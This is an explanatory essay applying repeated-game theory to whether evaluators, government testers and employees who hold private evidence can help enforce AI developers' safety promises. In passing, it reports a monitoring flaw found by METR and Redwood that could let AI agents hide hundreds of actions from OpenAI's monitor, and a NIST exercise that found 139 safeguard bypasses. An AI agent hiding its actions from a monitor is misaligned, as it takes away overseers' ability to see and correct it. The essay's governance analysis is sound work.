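# Private Knowledge of AI Developers' Safety Conduct: Can Confidential Evaluators, Government Testers and Employees Help Enforce Safety Promises?

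## Who knows whether an AI developer keeps its safety promises, and who may say so?

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish safety commitments about what they will or won't do to keep their models from causing serious harm. These commitments can cover testing before a release, protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could use to run it), or the share of a company's computing power that goes to safety research. Most are voluntary, and a company that breaks a voluntary commitment pays no fine.

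At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI and xAI, agreed to publish frameworks stating which risks from their models they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below those thresholds. They also promised, in the words of the UK government's announcement, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk enough.

If a signatory breaks this promise, its staff will have measured the model, compared the result with the threshold, judged the safeguards, and decided to release the model anyway. All of this happens inside the company, mostly before the release. Customers see a new model on sale and the company's own report on it, just as they would if the company had kept its promise.

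Outsiders can check some safety promises more easily than the promise to secure model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the White House secured from them in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, but on the security of model weights it was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public documentation. A company may guard its weights well but not publish how, because the details could help a thief. The public record therefore cannot show which companies are keeping this commitment.

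A promise about computing power is even harder to check. OpenAI had promised 20% of its total compute to its Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term dangers of advanced AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that it had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Customers could not have noticed this, and Leike's remark does not settle whether OpenAI fell short of the 20%. Checking that would require the company's allocation records, which only insiders can see.

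### What holds a voluntary promise in place

Keeping a safety promise takes time and money, and a developer's rivals keep working in the meantime. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance arrangements, describes how developers respond by revising their commitments unilaterally, and how when one weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. A newer commitment has much the same problem. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each is supposed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator who checks its safety controls and reports to a committee of the company's own board. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the Accord is not a law, and it specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method.

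If a developer breaks a safety promise, customers can switch to another developer, investors can sell their shares, governments can cancel contracts or pass laws, and employees can quit. Anyone who can penalize a developer in these ways is a responder. If a developer expects responders to react to a breach, its promise has some force even if no court will enforce it.

Economists study this kind of force with repeated games, models in which the same parties deal with each other again and again and can base what they do today on what the others did before. Kandori (2006), in *Repeated Games*, gives the basic result, called the folk theorem: although parties who meet once often have a reason to cheat, parties who keep meeting can sustain any outcome that benefits them all. According to Wolitzky's (2024) MIT lecture notes, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, this holds only if the parties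 care enough about the future, have enough information about past conduct to base rewards and punishments on it, and would really carry out the punishment.

The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a gain or loss in the next period matters to a party today. With a yearly δ of 0.9, a $100 loss next year counts as much as a $90 loss now, and a $100 loss in two years counts as much as an $81 loss now. A company that doubts it will survive the next two years has a low δ, because it may not exist when later gains and losses occur.

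In Wolitzky's main example, two partners choose in every period whether to make an effort. If both do, each earns 2. If only one does, that partner loses 1 and the other earns 3. If neither does, both earn nothing. Suppose one partner is a developer and the other is its customers, who see every breach and then leave for good. A breach earns the developer 3 once and nothing afterwards, while keeping the promise earns it 2 in every period. The developer therefore does at least as well by keeping the promise whenever δ is at least 1/3, so even a rather impatient company would keep it.

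Real responders see only signals, which are imperfect evidence of whether the developer kept its commitment, such as a test result, a news story or a resignation. Suppose a good signal arrives with probability *p* when the developer keeps its promise and with probability *q* when it does not, and customers leave at the first bad signal. Wolitzky's condition for good behaviour is then δ(3*p* − 2*q*) ≥ 1, where δ is the discount factor. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, δ must be at least 0.59. If *q* rises to 0.8, so that a cheating developer still looks fine four times out of five, δ must be at least 0.91. At *q* = 0.9, the signal carries no information about conduct, and no discount factor is high enough.

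Noise also hurts honest companies. With *p* at 0.9, one honest period in ten ends in a bad signal, and customers leave a developer that did nothing wrong. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real payoffs. But the condition implies that better evidence can substitute for patience, and disclosure rules are much more likely to improve the evidence than to make a company patient.

It also matters who sees the signal. A signal is public if all responders see it and know that the others see it. Wolitzky's example is a group of firms that each decide how much to produce and then all observe the same market price. In his example of private monitoring, each firm sets its own price and observes only its own sales. When a firm's sales fall, a rival may have undercut it or demand may have dropped, and the other firms have seen only their own sales. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to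 Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the difficulty of this case to the lack of common information, since whoever gets a bad private signal does not know what the others have seen and may do best to dismiss it as noise.

A single safety review can produce both a private and a public signal. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study how people might lose control of AI systems, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the two nonprofits could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

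Developers and their observers differ in one respect from the textbook case, in which a firm whose sales fall can respond on its own by cutting its price. The people who see a developer's safety conduct up close mostly cannot penalize the developer much, and the customers and investors who could do so mostly see what the developer chooses to publish.

### Who holds the private signals

An informed party is anyone outside a developer's leadership who has non-public evidence of its safety conduct. The three main kinds are government testers, evaluators and employees.

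Government testers are public bodies that test models before or after release, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers take part voluntarily, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre has no permanent legal standing. The evaluations CAISI describes cover what a model can do, which is only part of a safety promise. A tester may find that a model is dangerous and never learn what the company's managers did about it.

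Evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices under an agreement with it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often have only black-box access, meaning they can send the model queries and read its answers, and that they get days rather than weeks. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a recent case in which SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

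Embedded evaluators see far more because they work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic and can see about as much of its internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture.

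Employees are best placed to know who asked for a delay, who refused it, and how much compute a safety team actually got. They also risk their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said they were fired for being outspoken or for contact with outside researchers. An employee who does speak can have an effect. After Leike resigned from OpenAI, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that the company's chief executive and president replied publicly within days. But Leike had already left and provided no documents to support his judgement, so readers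 had to decide whether to trust him or his former employer.

| Informed party | What it sees | What keeps it silent | What it can do on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tester | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Its agreement with the developer; classification, where the tests are secret; caution among its political superiors | Give the developer feedback and inform other agencies. It cannot make a developer hand over a model |
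| Evaluator | Anything from a model's answers to internal code, documents and staff, depending on its access | A nondisclosure agreement, or a clause that requires the developer's consent to publication; the wish for access to the next model | Publish what its contract allows, say openly how limited its access was, or turn the work down |
| Employee | Internal decisions, the division of computing power, records of incidents | Company rules on sensitive information; fear of dismissal | Object internally, resign, or speak in general terms after leaving |

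### Why secrecy is often reasonable

This table alone does not show that everyone in it should be free to talk, because there are reasonable arguments for confidentiality.

One concern about giving evaluators access is that they may learn trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can see a model's log-probabilities (the likelihoods it assigns to possible next words) may be able to infer its size and architecture. An evaluator who reviews several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same worry about embedded evaluators, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, and one measure under discussion would stop evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another.

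Other information would help attackers. People who test safeguards learn how to get round them, and Charnock and colleagues list bypass strategies and weaknesses in safety filters among the information that could help an adversary. In their review of OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Publishing the details before OpenAI had fixed the flaw would have been reckless. OpenAI says that it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes, so the public must rely on OpenAI's statement for now.

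NPR found no law that obliges developers to let outside evaluators in. A developer that expects every finding to reach the press can refuse them access, and then nobody outside the company has private information about its conduct. Charnock and colleagues propose nondisclosure agreements, which are contracts that forbid someone to reveal stated information, among the safeguards that would make wider access acceptable to developers. Some confidentiality therefore gives outsiders knowledge they would not otherwise have.

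Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Deciding what counts as confidential is hard because, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, the information a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A clause written only to protect trade secrets can therefore prevent an evaluator from publishing important findings about risk. Wang and colleagues think that companies could probably disclose somewhat more about their conduct without harming their finances, reputation or security.

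Governments may also withhold safety findings for political reasons. In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to get round the safeguards of AI systems in an exercise run by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST never published the report on the exercise. Officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

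The current American framework for testing the most capable models is also secret. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Outsiders cannot read the rules of the tests, and it is hard to see which trade secret publishing them would reveal.

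Two questions follow. Can responders punish a broken promise if the people who saw it broken stay silent? And what would let those people speak without revealing secrets worth keeping or losing the access that let them see it?

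## Why is it harder to punish a breach that each party sees only privately?

Suppose five companies buy the same developer's model. The developer has promised to run certain safety tests before each release, and it saves $30 million if it skips them. No buyer can see whether it ran the tests, but each has some evidence of its own, such as odd behaviour in the product or a remark from a former engineer. If the developer broke its promise, each buyer sees a warning with probability 0.6. If it kept its promise, each buyer still sees a false warning with probability 0.05. In either case the warnings are independent, so one buyer's warning doesn't change the chance that another buyer sees one.

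The buyers can punish the developer with a boycott, which costs it $100 million if at least three of the five join and nothing if fewer do. This is a coordinated sanction, a punishment that hurts only if enough responders impose it together. A buyer that joins a failed boycott loses $1 million because it has rebuilt its software around another model for nothing. A buyer that joins a successful one gains $1 million, say because the developer offers it better terms. A buyer that stays out neither gains nor loses. So a buyer should join only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that at least two of the other four will join.

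With these invented numbers, the buyers' combined evidence is easy to measure. After a breach, the probability that at least three of the five see a warning is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or about 68%. After compliance, replacing 0.6 with 0.05 and 0.4 with 0.95 gives about 0.1%. If every warned buyer joined the boycott, skipping the tests would save the developer $30 million but lose it an expected $68 million. The developer would therefore run the tests, and it would suffer an undeserved boycott less than once in 800 releases.

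### Why a warned buyer stays out

Suppose the five buyers agree to do this, and the developer, knowing about the agreement, runs its tests. One buyer then sees a warning. It expects the developer to have complied, so it concludes that the warning is a false alarm. The boycott will succeed only if at least two of the other four buyers have also had a false alarm about the same release. The probability of that is 6 × 0.05² × 0.95² + 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴, or 1.4%. If the buyer joins, it will almost certainly lose $1 million. Joining would make sense only if a successful boycott were worth at least about 70 times what a failed one costs.

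So the buyer does not punish the developer, and the other four buyers would make the same choice in its place. The developer can work this out too, so it skips the tests. On average, three of the five buyers then see a warning and ignore it.

The warning does not change what a buyer expects the others to do. A buyer that saw nothing unusual would also put the chance of two other warnings at 1.4%. Better detection does not help either. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, a warned buyer that still expected compliance would put the chance of two other false alarms at 0.06% and would have even less reason to join.

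The buyers may come to expect a breach. Each then thinks there is an 82% chance that at least two of the other four have seen a warning, which is enough to make joining the boycott worthwhile. But a buyer that has seen no warning makes the same estimate, so it wants to join too. All five boycott regardless of what they have seen, and the developer loses $100 million whether or not it runs the tests, so it still has no reason to run them.

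Suppose one published report replaces the five private warnings. It contains a warning with probability 0.6 after a breach and 0.05 after compliance, so it is only as reliable as a single buyer's evidence was. All five buyers read it, know that the others have read it, and agree to boycott whenever it contains a warning. A buyer that expects compliance will still think the warning is a false alarm, but it knows that the other four have read the same warning and are about to join the boycott, so it does best to join too. A boycott now follows 60% of breaches and 5% of compliant releases. Skipping the tests saves the developer $30 million but raises its expected loss by $55 million, so it runs them.

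One mediocre public report deters the developer, although the five buyers' much better private evidence did not. However, a developer that keeps its promise still faces a boycott after one release in 20. The report also does not guarantee a response, because if every buyer expects the others to ignore it, each is right to ignore it too.

### What economists have proved

*Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) uses an example of two partners who meet twice to show how general the problem is. In the first round, each decides whether to make an effort, with the same payoffs as in the earlier partnership example. In the second round, which stands for the rest of their relationship, they can coordinate on a good outcome worth 3 to each or a bad one worth 1 to each, and they get nothing if their choices do not match. If they could see each other's effort, they would agree to choose the good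 outcome only if both had worked. A partner who shirked would then gain 1 in the first round but lose 2 in the second.

With independent private signals, this agreement fails even if the signals are wrong only one time in a million. If the agreement calls for both partners to work in the first round, one partner's signal contains no information about the other's. Each partner therefore expects the same second-round choice from the other whatever its own signal was, so its own best choice doesn't depend on its signal either. First-round effort then has no effect on the second round, so both partners shirk. The proof assumes that neither partner chooses at random and that each strictly prefers its planned choice to the alternatives.

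Even such a tiny error rate makes a big difference. *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (2021) points out that under a strategy in which the other side never cheats, a bad signal can only come from an error, however rare errors are.

Matsushima's *On the theory of repeated games with private information* (1991) found the same failure in an indefinitely repeated game. In his example, each player can monitor the others almost perfectly, but the only reasonable equilibrium without randomisation is for everyone to act in every round as they would if they met only once. In the partnership game, this means nobody ever makes an effort.

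Wolitzky sets out the assumptions behind the result. The one-off game must have a single equilibrium, which involves no randomising. The players' signals must be independent, and every signal must be possible whatever anyone does, so that no signal ever proves a breach. "Reasonable" means that a player ignores information irrelevant to what the others have seen or will do. This last assumption is the easiest to dispute, because a player who is indifferent between two actions loses nothing by letting an irrelevant signal decide. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, later proved that cooperation is possible in the prisoners' dilemma with independent signals, so the 1991 result does not rule out cooperation in general.

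Compte (2002), in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, studies a prisoners' dilemma with imperfect private signals. The players are restricted to trigger strategies, in which a player who starts to defect never cooperates again. Compte shows that if the players are patient enough, any equilibrium of this kind gives them little more than the worst payoff they could force on each other. Patience makes cooperation easier when signals are public, but it does not help here. A customer who threatens to leave for good at the first bad sign is using a trigger strategy.

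### What changes if buyers share their errors

Independence is a strong assumption that is often false. Matsushima (2002), in *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts*, gives the example of two firms that cannot see each other's prices. In a recession both lose sales, so when one firm gets a bad signal, the other is more likely to have had one too.

The same thing can happen to the five buyers. Suppose that for half of all releases they share one source of evidence, such as a widely repeated rumour, so either all of them see a warning or none does. For the other half, they see independent warnings as before. A buyer that sees a warning but thinks it is a false alarm now puts the chance that at least two others have seen one at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.014, or about 51%, which is just enough to make it join. The table compares the three cases, assuming that every warned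 buyer keeps to the agreement.

| How warnings reach the five buyers | Chance, for a warned buyer that expects compliance, that two others are also warned | Boycotts after a breach | Boycotts after compliance | Do warned buyers join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately and independently | 1.4% | 68% | 0.1% | No |
| From a common source half the time | 51% | 64% | 2.6% | Yes, barely |
| From one shared report | 100% | 60% | 5% | Yes |

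The evidence gets less accurate from top to bottom, but the buyers become better able to act on it because their mistakes coincide. Even independent warnings tend to arrive together after a breach, but that doesn't help a buyer that expects no breach. Such a buyer assumes its warning is false, so it cares only whether the others received a false warning too.

Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, work out how correlated two parties' private observations must be for a threat of punishment to work. In their example, two traders exchange fruit twice. Good fruit occasionally spoils on the way, and neither trader can see what the other sent or received. They would like to trade good fruit in the first round and punish bad fruit by refusing to trade in the second. If the two shipments spoil independently, a trader who receives rotten fruit assumes it spoiled on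 the way and carries on trading. If spoilage is correlated, for example because the same weather affects both shipments, the threat can work, but only when the correlation is above a threshold. That threshold is lower when a trader has less to lose by refusing to trade while the other still wants to. When the correlation falls slightly short, somewhat more spoilage can even help, because a trader with rotten fruit then finds it more plausible that the other has some too.

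### What changes if the developer sometimes cheats

Independent warnings can also become useful if the buyers have real doubts about the developer. Suppose they all think, and know that they all think, that it skips its tests for one release in ten. After a warning, a buyer raises its estimate that the developer skipped them from 10% to 57%, and puts the chance that two others were also warned at about 47%. That is slightly too low for the buyer to join the punishment, but it would join if its initial estimate were 12%. Above an initial estimate of about 78%, buyers join even without a warning, so the punishment no longer depends on the evidence. Warnings therefore affect buyers' decisions only between these two levels. A developer with an excellent reputation is the hardest to punish, because its customers dismiss warnings as false alarms.

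In equilibrium the buyers' doubts must be correct, so the developer must cheat about one time in nine. It will do this only if cheating and complying are equally profitable, which requires the boycott to cost it about $44 million. If the boycott costs $100 million, complying is much more profitable, so the developer never cheats. The buyers then go back to ignoring their warnings, and the threat of a boycott is no longer credible.

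Bhaskar and van Damme find the same thing with a customer and a seller who trade indefinitely. If the seller always supplied good quality, the customer would blame a bad product on bad luck and keep buying. The seller therefore has to cheat sometimes for the customer to have a reason to stop buying, but a very patient seller would rather not cheat, because its future sales are worth too much. In the fruit trade, as spoilage becomes very rare, the share of traders who are honest in the first round approaches the saving from sending bad fruit divided by the loss from the later refusal to trade. With a saving of 1, that share approaches a half if the loss is 2 and a quarter if the loss is 4.

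The published version of the paper, Bhaskar and van Damme (2002), still concludes that such strategies support partial cooperation but cannot come close to full cooperation, even if monitoring is almost perfect. Approaching full cooperation requires something more, such as a random public event that everyone uses to coordinate when to forgive. Partial cooperation is of limited value for safety promises, because a developer that runs its tests eight times out of nine may skip them on the model where they matter most.

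### Knowing what the others know

Proof of a breach may not be enough to make a buyer punish it. Suppose an engineer shows one of the five buyers internal records of the skipped tests. That buyer now knows that the developer broke its promise, and it puts the chance that at least two of the others have seen warnings at 82%. But it also knows that the others expect compliance and will dismiss those warnings, so it stays out of any punishment. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) describes a firm in the same position. The firm sees a price so low that its rival must have overproduced, but an immediate joint punishment is impossible because nobody else knows what the firm knows.

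Suppose next that all five buyers get proof, each in a separate confidential call from an evaluator. The breach is now mutual knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2005) defines as something that each member of a group knows. The members may not know that the others know it, so each buyer may believe that it was the only one to get a call. For the breach to be common knowledge, every buyer would also have to know that every buyer knows about it, and so on without end.

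Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, asked whether people can get most of the benefit of common knowledge by sending each other enough messages. His two players have to coordinate, and only one of them learns which situation they are in. In a similar example, two buyers are considering a boycott that works only if both join. The developer breaks its promise on one release in ten, and buyer A always finds out. If there was a breach, A's computer automatically emails B, B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. As before, a joiner gains $1 million if the boycott succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails. Joining also costs $1 million if there was no breach.

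The reasoning, which Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, set out for two generals planning an attack, goes as follows:

1. If B gets no email, it is 99.9% sure that there was no breach, so it stays out.
2. If A has emailed B and gets no confirmation, either A's email or B's reply got lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, because B could reply only if the email arrived. So A thinks that B has probably heard nothing and will stay out, and A stays out too.
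3. If B has received one email, confirmed it and heard nothing more, it thinks that its confirmation probably got lost. In that case A is at step 2 and stays out, so B stays out.

The same argument applies after every further email. The buyers never boycott, even after ten confirmations, when each buyer knows about the breach and knows that the other knows.

This conclusion is hard to believe, and economists and philosophers disagree about what to make of it. Strzalecki points out that people do not carry such reasoning to its end. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that it would be rational to coordinate in these situations. He attributes the contrary conclusion to the model's assumption that the players have common knowledge that they are all rational. *Faulty Communication*, however, finds that the result still holds when the messages are timed more realistically,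 and when there are more than two players who meet in public but never all together.

Two real companies with ten confirmations would probably act. But the sceptics' objection has much less force for the five buyers, because they fail at the first step of the reasoning, when a buyer has one private warning and does not know what the others have seen.

Morris and Shin also show that the obstacle comes from the players' separate interests. If the two generals were following an order to attack whenever the first knew that the enemy was unprepared and the second had received a message, one message would be enough. With a 1% loss rate, the attack would go ahead in 99% of the cases that called for it. Five departments of one government could follow such an order, but five competing companies each have to decide whether joining is in their own interest.

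Those companies don't need perfect common knowledge either. Morris and Shin use a weaker condition called common *p*-belief, meaning that everyone believes something with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on. If *p* is close enough to 1, the players can coordinate almost as well as with common knowledge. Suppose a newspaper publishes the evidence against the developer, and each of the five buyers reads it with probability 0.9. A buyer that has read the story puts the chance that at least two of the others have read it at 99.6%, so it can join the boycott without asking any of them.

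## Can sanctions work if the informed parties stay silent?

A responder that can hurt the developer by itself can act on its own evidence without guessing what anyone else has seen. Suppose one informed party has the same evidence as one of the five buyers, a warning that appears with probability 0.6 after a breach and 0.05 after compliance. If it punishes whenever it sees a warning, a breach raises the chance of punishment by 0.55. To deter a breach, the punishment must therefore cost the developer at least 1/0.55, or about $1.80, for every dollar it saves by breaking its promise. If skipping the tests saves $30 million, the punishment must cost at least about $55 million.

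Late punishment and weak evidence both raise this figure. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a punishment that comes a year after the breach must cost about $2 for every dollar saved. Even an immediate punishment must cost $4 per dollar saved if the informed party notices only three breaches in ten, and $20 if it notices one in ten.

Few informed parties can do that much damage. An evaluator can refuse further work, but the developer then loses only a test it chose to arrange. An employee can resign, but one resignation will rarely cost a large company $55 million. A whole team's departure might, but that would be a coordinated sanction, since the members would have to agree to leave together. Large investors and cloud computing providers could impose such losses, but they are rarely informed parties.

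A government is the main exception, because it can have both the evidence and the power to act on it. Without telling anyone outside the government, its testers can warn the officials who buy AI models or who could restrict their sale.

The government must also be willing to act on the warning. Suppose it thinks that the developer skips its tests for one release in ten, and that punishing an innocent developer would be as bad as letting a guilty one go. After a warning, it would consider a breach more likely than not and act, whereas a buyer with the same doubts would still not join the sanctions because it would expect too few others to join. But a government that is sure of the developer's honesty will dismiss the warning, just as the buyers did. A law or contract that fixes the penalty in advance avoids this problem because the official who receives the warning does not have to believe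 it.

### Cooperation without communication

Most responders cannot do enough damage alone. Economists have found several ways that parties can sustain cooperation without talking to each other, but each depends on conditions that may not hold for AI developers.

Sanctions can work without communication when private signals are nearly public. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, study private signals that are noisy copies of a single public signal, so each party is almost certain that the others received the same one. They start from an equilibrium with public signals in which each party would do strictly worse by deviating. That equilibrium still works with almost-public signals if the parties' behaviour depends only on the last few signals, but it typically breaks down if early signals can affect behaviour forever.

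Suppose buyers agree to stay away whenever either of the last two safety reports was bad, and one buyer misreads a report. Two reports later, the mistake no longer matters. If they had instead agreed to leave for good after the first bad report, a buyer that misread a report would keep wondering whether the others had left. After a long run of good reports, it might be almost sure that they were all still buying, and it would start buying again.

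An earlier paper by Mailath and Morris, *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, used this idea to derive a folk theorem for signals that are both almost public and almost perfect. In *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, Mailath and Olszewski (2008) call part of the original argument fundamentally flawed and give a new proof.

The theorem suits a newspaper story that nearly every buyer reads, but not confidential evidence. A government tester may see a model's answers, an evaluator may see internal documents, and an engineer may hear a manager refuse a delay. None of them can assume the others have seen the same thing.

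### Strategies that do not depend on what others know

In a second approach, players don't need to guess what others have seen. Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that patient players with sufficiently accurate private signals can reach any outcome that is better for both than mutual defection, even if their signals are independent. Wolitzky explains the method with two players who each cooperate in a good state and defect in a bad state.

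The partnership game, in which mutual effort earns each partner 2 and shirking alone earns 3, shows how it works. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the signals are perfect for now. The partners follow two rules:

1. A partner who is working and sees the other shirk starts shirking with probability 5.6%. Otherwise it carries on working.
2. A partner who is shirking and sees the other work goes back to work with probability 5.6%. Otherwise it carries on shirking.

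A partner who shirks gains 1 today but runs a 5.6% risk of losing all its future earnings, which are worth 18 today. The expected loss equals the gain, so the partner is indifferent between working and shirking. The second rule also makes it indifferent when the other partner is shirking. Since it never has a reason to prefer one action, it loses nothing by basing its choice on its own signal, and it doesn't need to know what the other partner has seen. Economists call this a belief-free equilibrium. If the signals are slightly wrong, the two probabilities change slightly and the partners still cooperate almost all the time.

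*The Folk Theorem for Games with Private Almost-Perfect Monitoring* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2006) extends the result from the prisoners' dilemma to nearly all games with any finite number of players. The only condition is that payoffs vary enough for the players to reward or punish each player separately.

"Almost perfect" is a demanding condition. The five buyers' evidence misses 40% of breaches and gives a false alarm after 5% of compliant releases. With that evidence, the two-state strategy can still work if cheating gains little. Suppose that cheating gains as much as one period of mutual cooperation is worth, and that a player who cooperates alone loses the same amount. The strategy then needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 with perfect signals and at least 0.91 with the buyers' evidence. If the gain is more than about 1.2 times the value of a period's cooperation, the strategy fails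 with the buyers' evidence however patient the players are. A developer that could release a major model months before its rivals by skipping its tests may well gain more than that.

The strategy also depends on knowing exactly how patient the other side is. The 5.6% in the example is right only if the partner's discount factor is 0.9. At 0.8, the partner would gain 1 by shirking and expect to lose only 0.44, so it would shirk. At 0.95, it would strictly prefer to work, so it would never carry out a punishment.

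Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, study strategies that remain optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor. Players would need such strategies if they knew only that everyone was fairly patient. In the prisoners' dilemma with independent private signals, the only equilibrium outcome of this kind is for both players to defect in every round. This matters here because outsiders do not know a developer's discount factor, which depends on things like its cash reserves and its private view of whether it will survive competition.

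Wolitzky mentions another reason for doubt, which is that indifferent players should respond to small changes in their circumstances rather than to an old signal that gives them no information. A buyer that is indifferent between two developers' models will probably choose whichever is cheaper that month, whatever warning it saw last year.

### The general theorem and its limits

Sugaya (2011), in the working paper *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proves a much more general result, which holds even when signals are neither almost public nor almost perfect and the players have no separate channel of communication. The players must be sufficiently patient, and each must be able to receive enough different signals. Twice the total number of actions available to all players is enough. For a developer and five buyers with two options each, that is 24 different signals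 per party, whereas each buyer in the example can receive only two, a warning or no warning. Sugaya notes that the proof also works with somewhat fewer signals. The version published in 2022 states the theorem for two players only.

In Sugaya's construction, the players divide time into long review phases. At the start of each phase, every player chooses between a generous strategy and a harsh one. This choice determines how well the next player in a ring does. Both strategies are equally good for the player choosing, so it is willing to base the choice on what it saw in the previous phase. Players collect many signals within a phase before judging anyone, which averages out the noise.

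But these players still exchange messages through their actions, for example by choosing one action to report a good history and another to report a bad one. A buyer might vary the size of its orders according to a code. An evaluator that has signed a nondisclosure agreement would hardly be safer revealing a confidential finding in code than in writing.

Long reviews also need many observations. According to Wolitzky, the longest useful review lasts about 1/(1 − δ) periods, where δ is the discount factor. If a developer makes one major release a year and its yearly discount factor is 0.9, the review would cover about ten releases. A breach on the second release might do its harm long before the review ended.

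Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit that applies to every strategy, whether signals are public or private. Wolitzky's lecture notes give it as:

gain from cheating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance )

Detectability measures how much cheating changes the probabilities of the signals, relative to how likely each signal is under compliance. For a single warning that occurs with probability 0.6 if the developer cheats and 0.05 if it complies, detectability is 0.55²/0.05 + 0.55²/0.95, or about 6.4. The variance measures how much the developer's earnings vary from period to period while everyone follows the equilibrium. It must be positive because rewards and punishments must sometimes follow the signals, even when the developer is honest.

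Suppose all the evidence about a release amounts to one such warning. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a gain of $30 million, the developer's earnings must have a standard deviation of at least $4 million. If breaches produce a warning only one time in ten, this minimum rises to about $44 million. With the original evidence but a gain of $300 million, it is $40 million. Keeping it at $4 million despite the larger gain would require a discount factor of about 0.999, because the term under the square root must grow a hundredfold to offset a tenfold gain. Meeting the minimum does not guarantee cooperation, but cooperation is impossible without it, whatever strategy the responders use. Breaches that bring large one-off gains are therefore especially hard to deter when the evidence is weak.

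### What people do in practice

Folk theorems describe outcomes that parties could sustain, but many other outcomes are usually possible too. Mailath and Olszewski write, "The folk theorem is not positive economics."

People cooperate more in the laboratory than the negative results would suggest. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), pairs of subjects played a prisoners' dilemma that continued after each round with probability 0.9. Some saw exactly what the other player had done, while others got public or private signals that were wrong 10% of the time. Subjects cooperated about as often with private signals as in the other two versions. They used more lenient strategies, which did not start punishing after a single bad signal.

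In *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2018) compared private signals that were right 90% of the time with signals that were right 60% of the time. The less accurate signals produced a worse result. They estimate that about 70% of their subjects followed some form of generous tit-for-tat, meaning they cooperated more often after a good signal than after a bad one, but sometimes cooperated after a bad one too.

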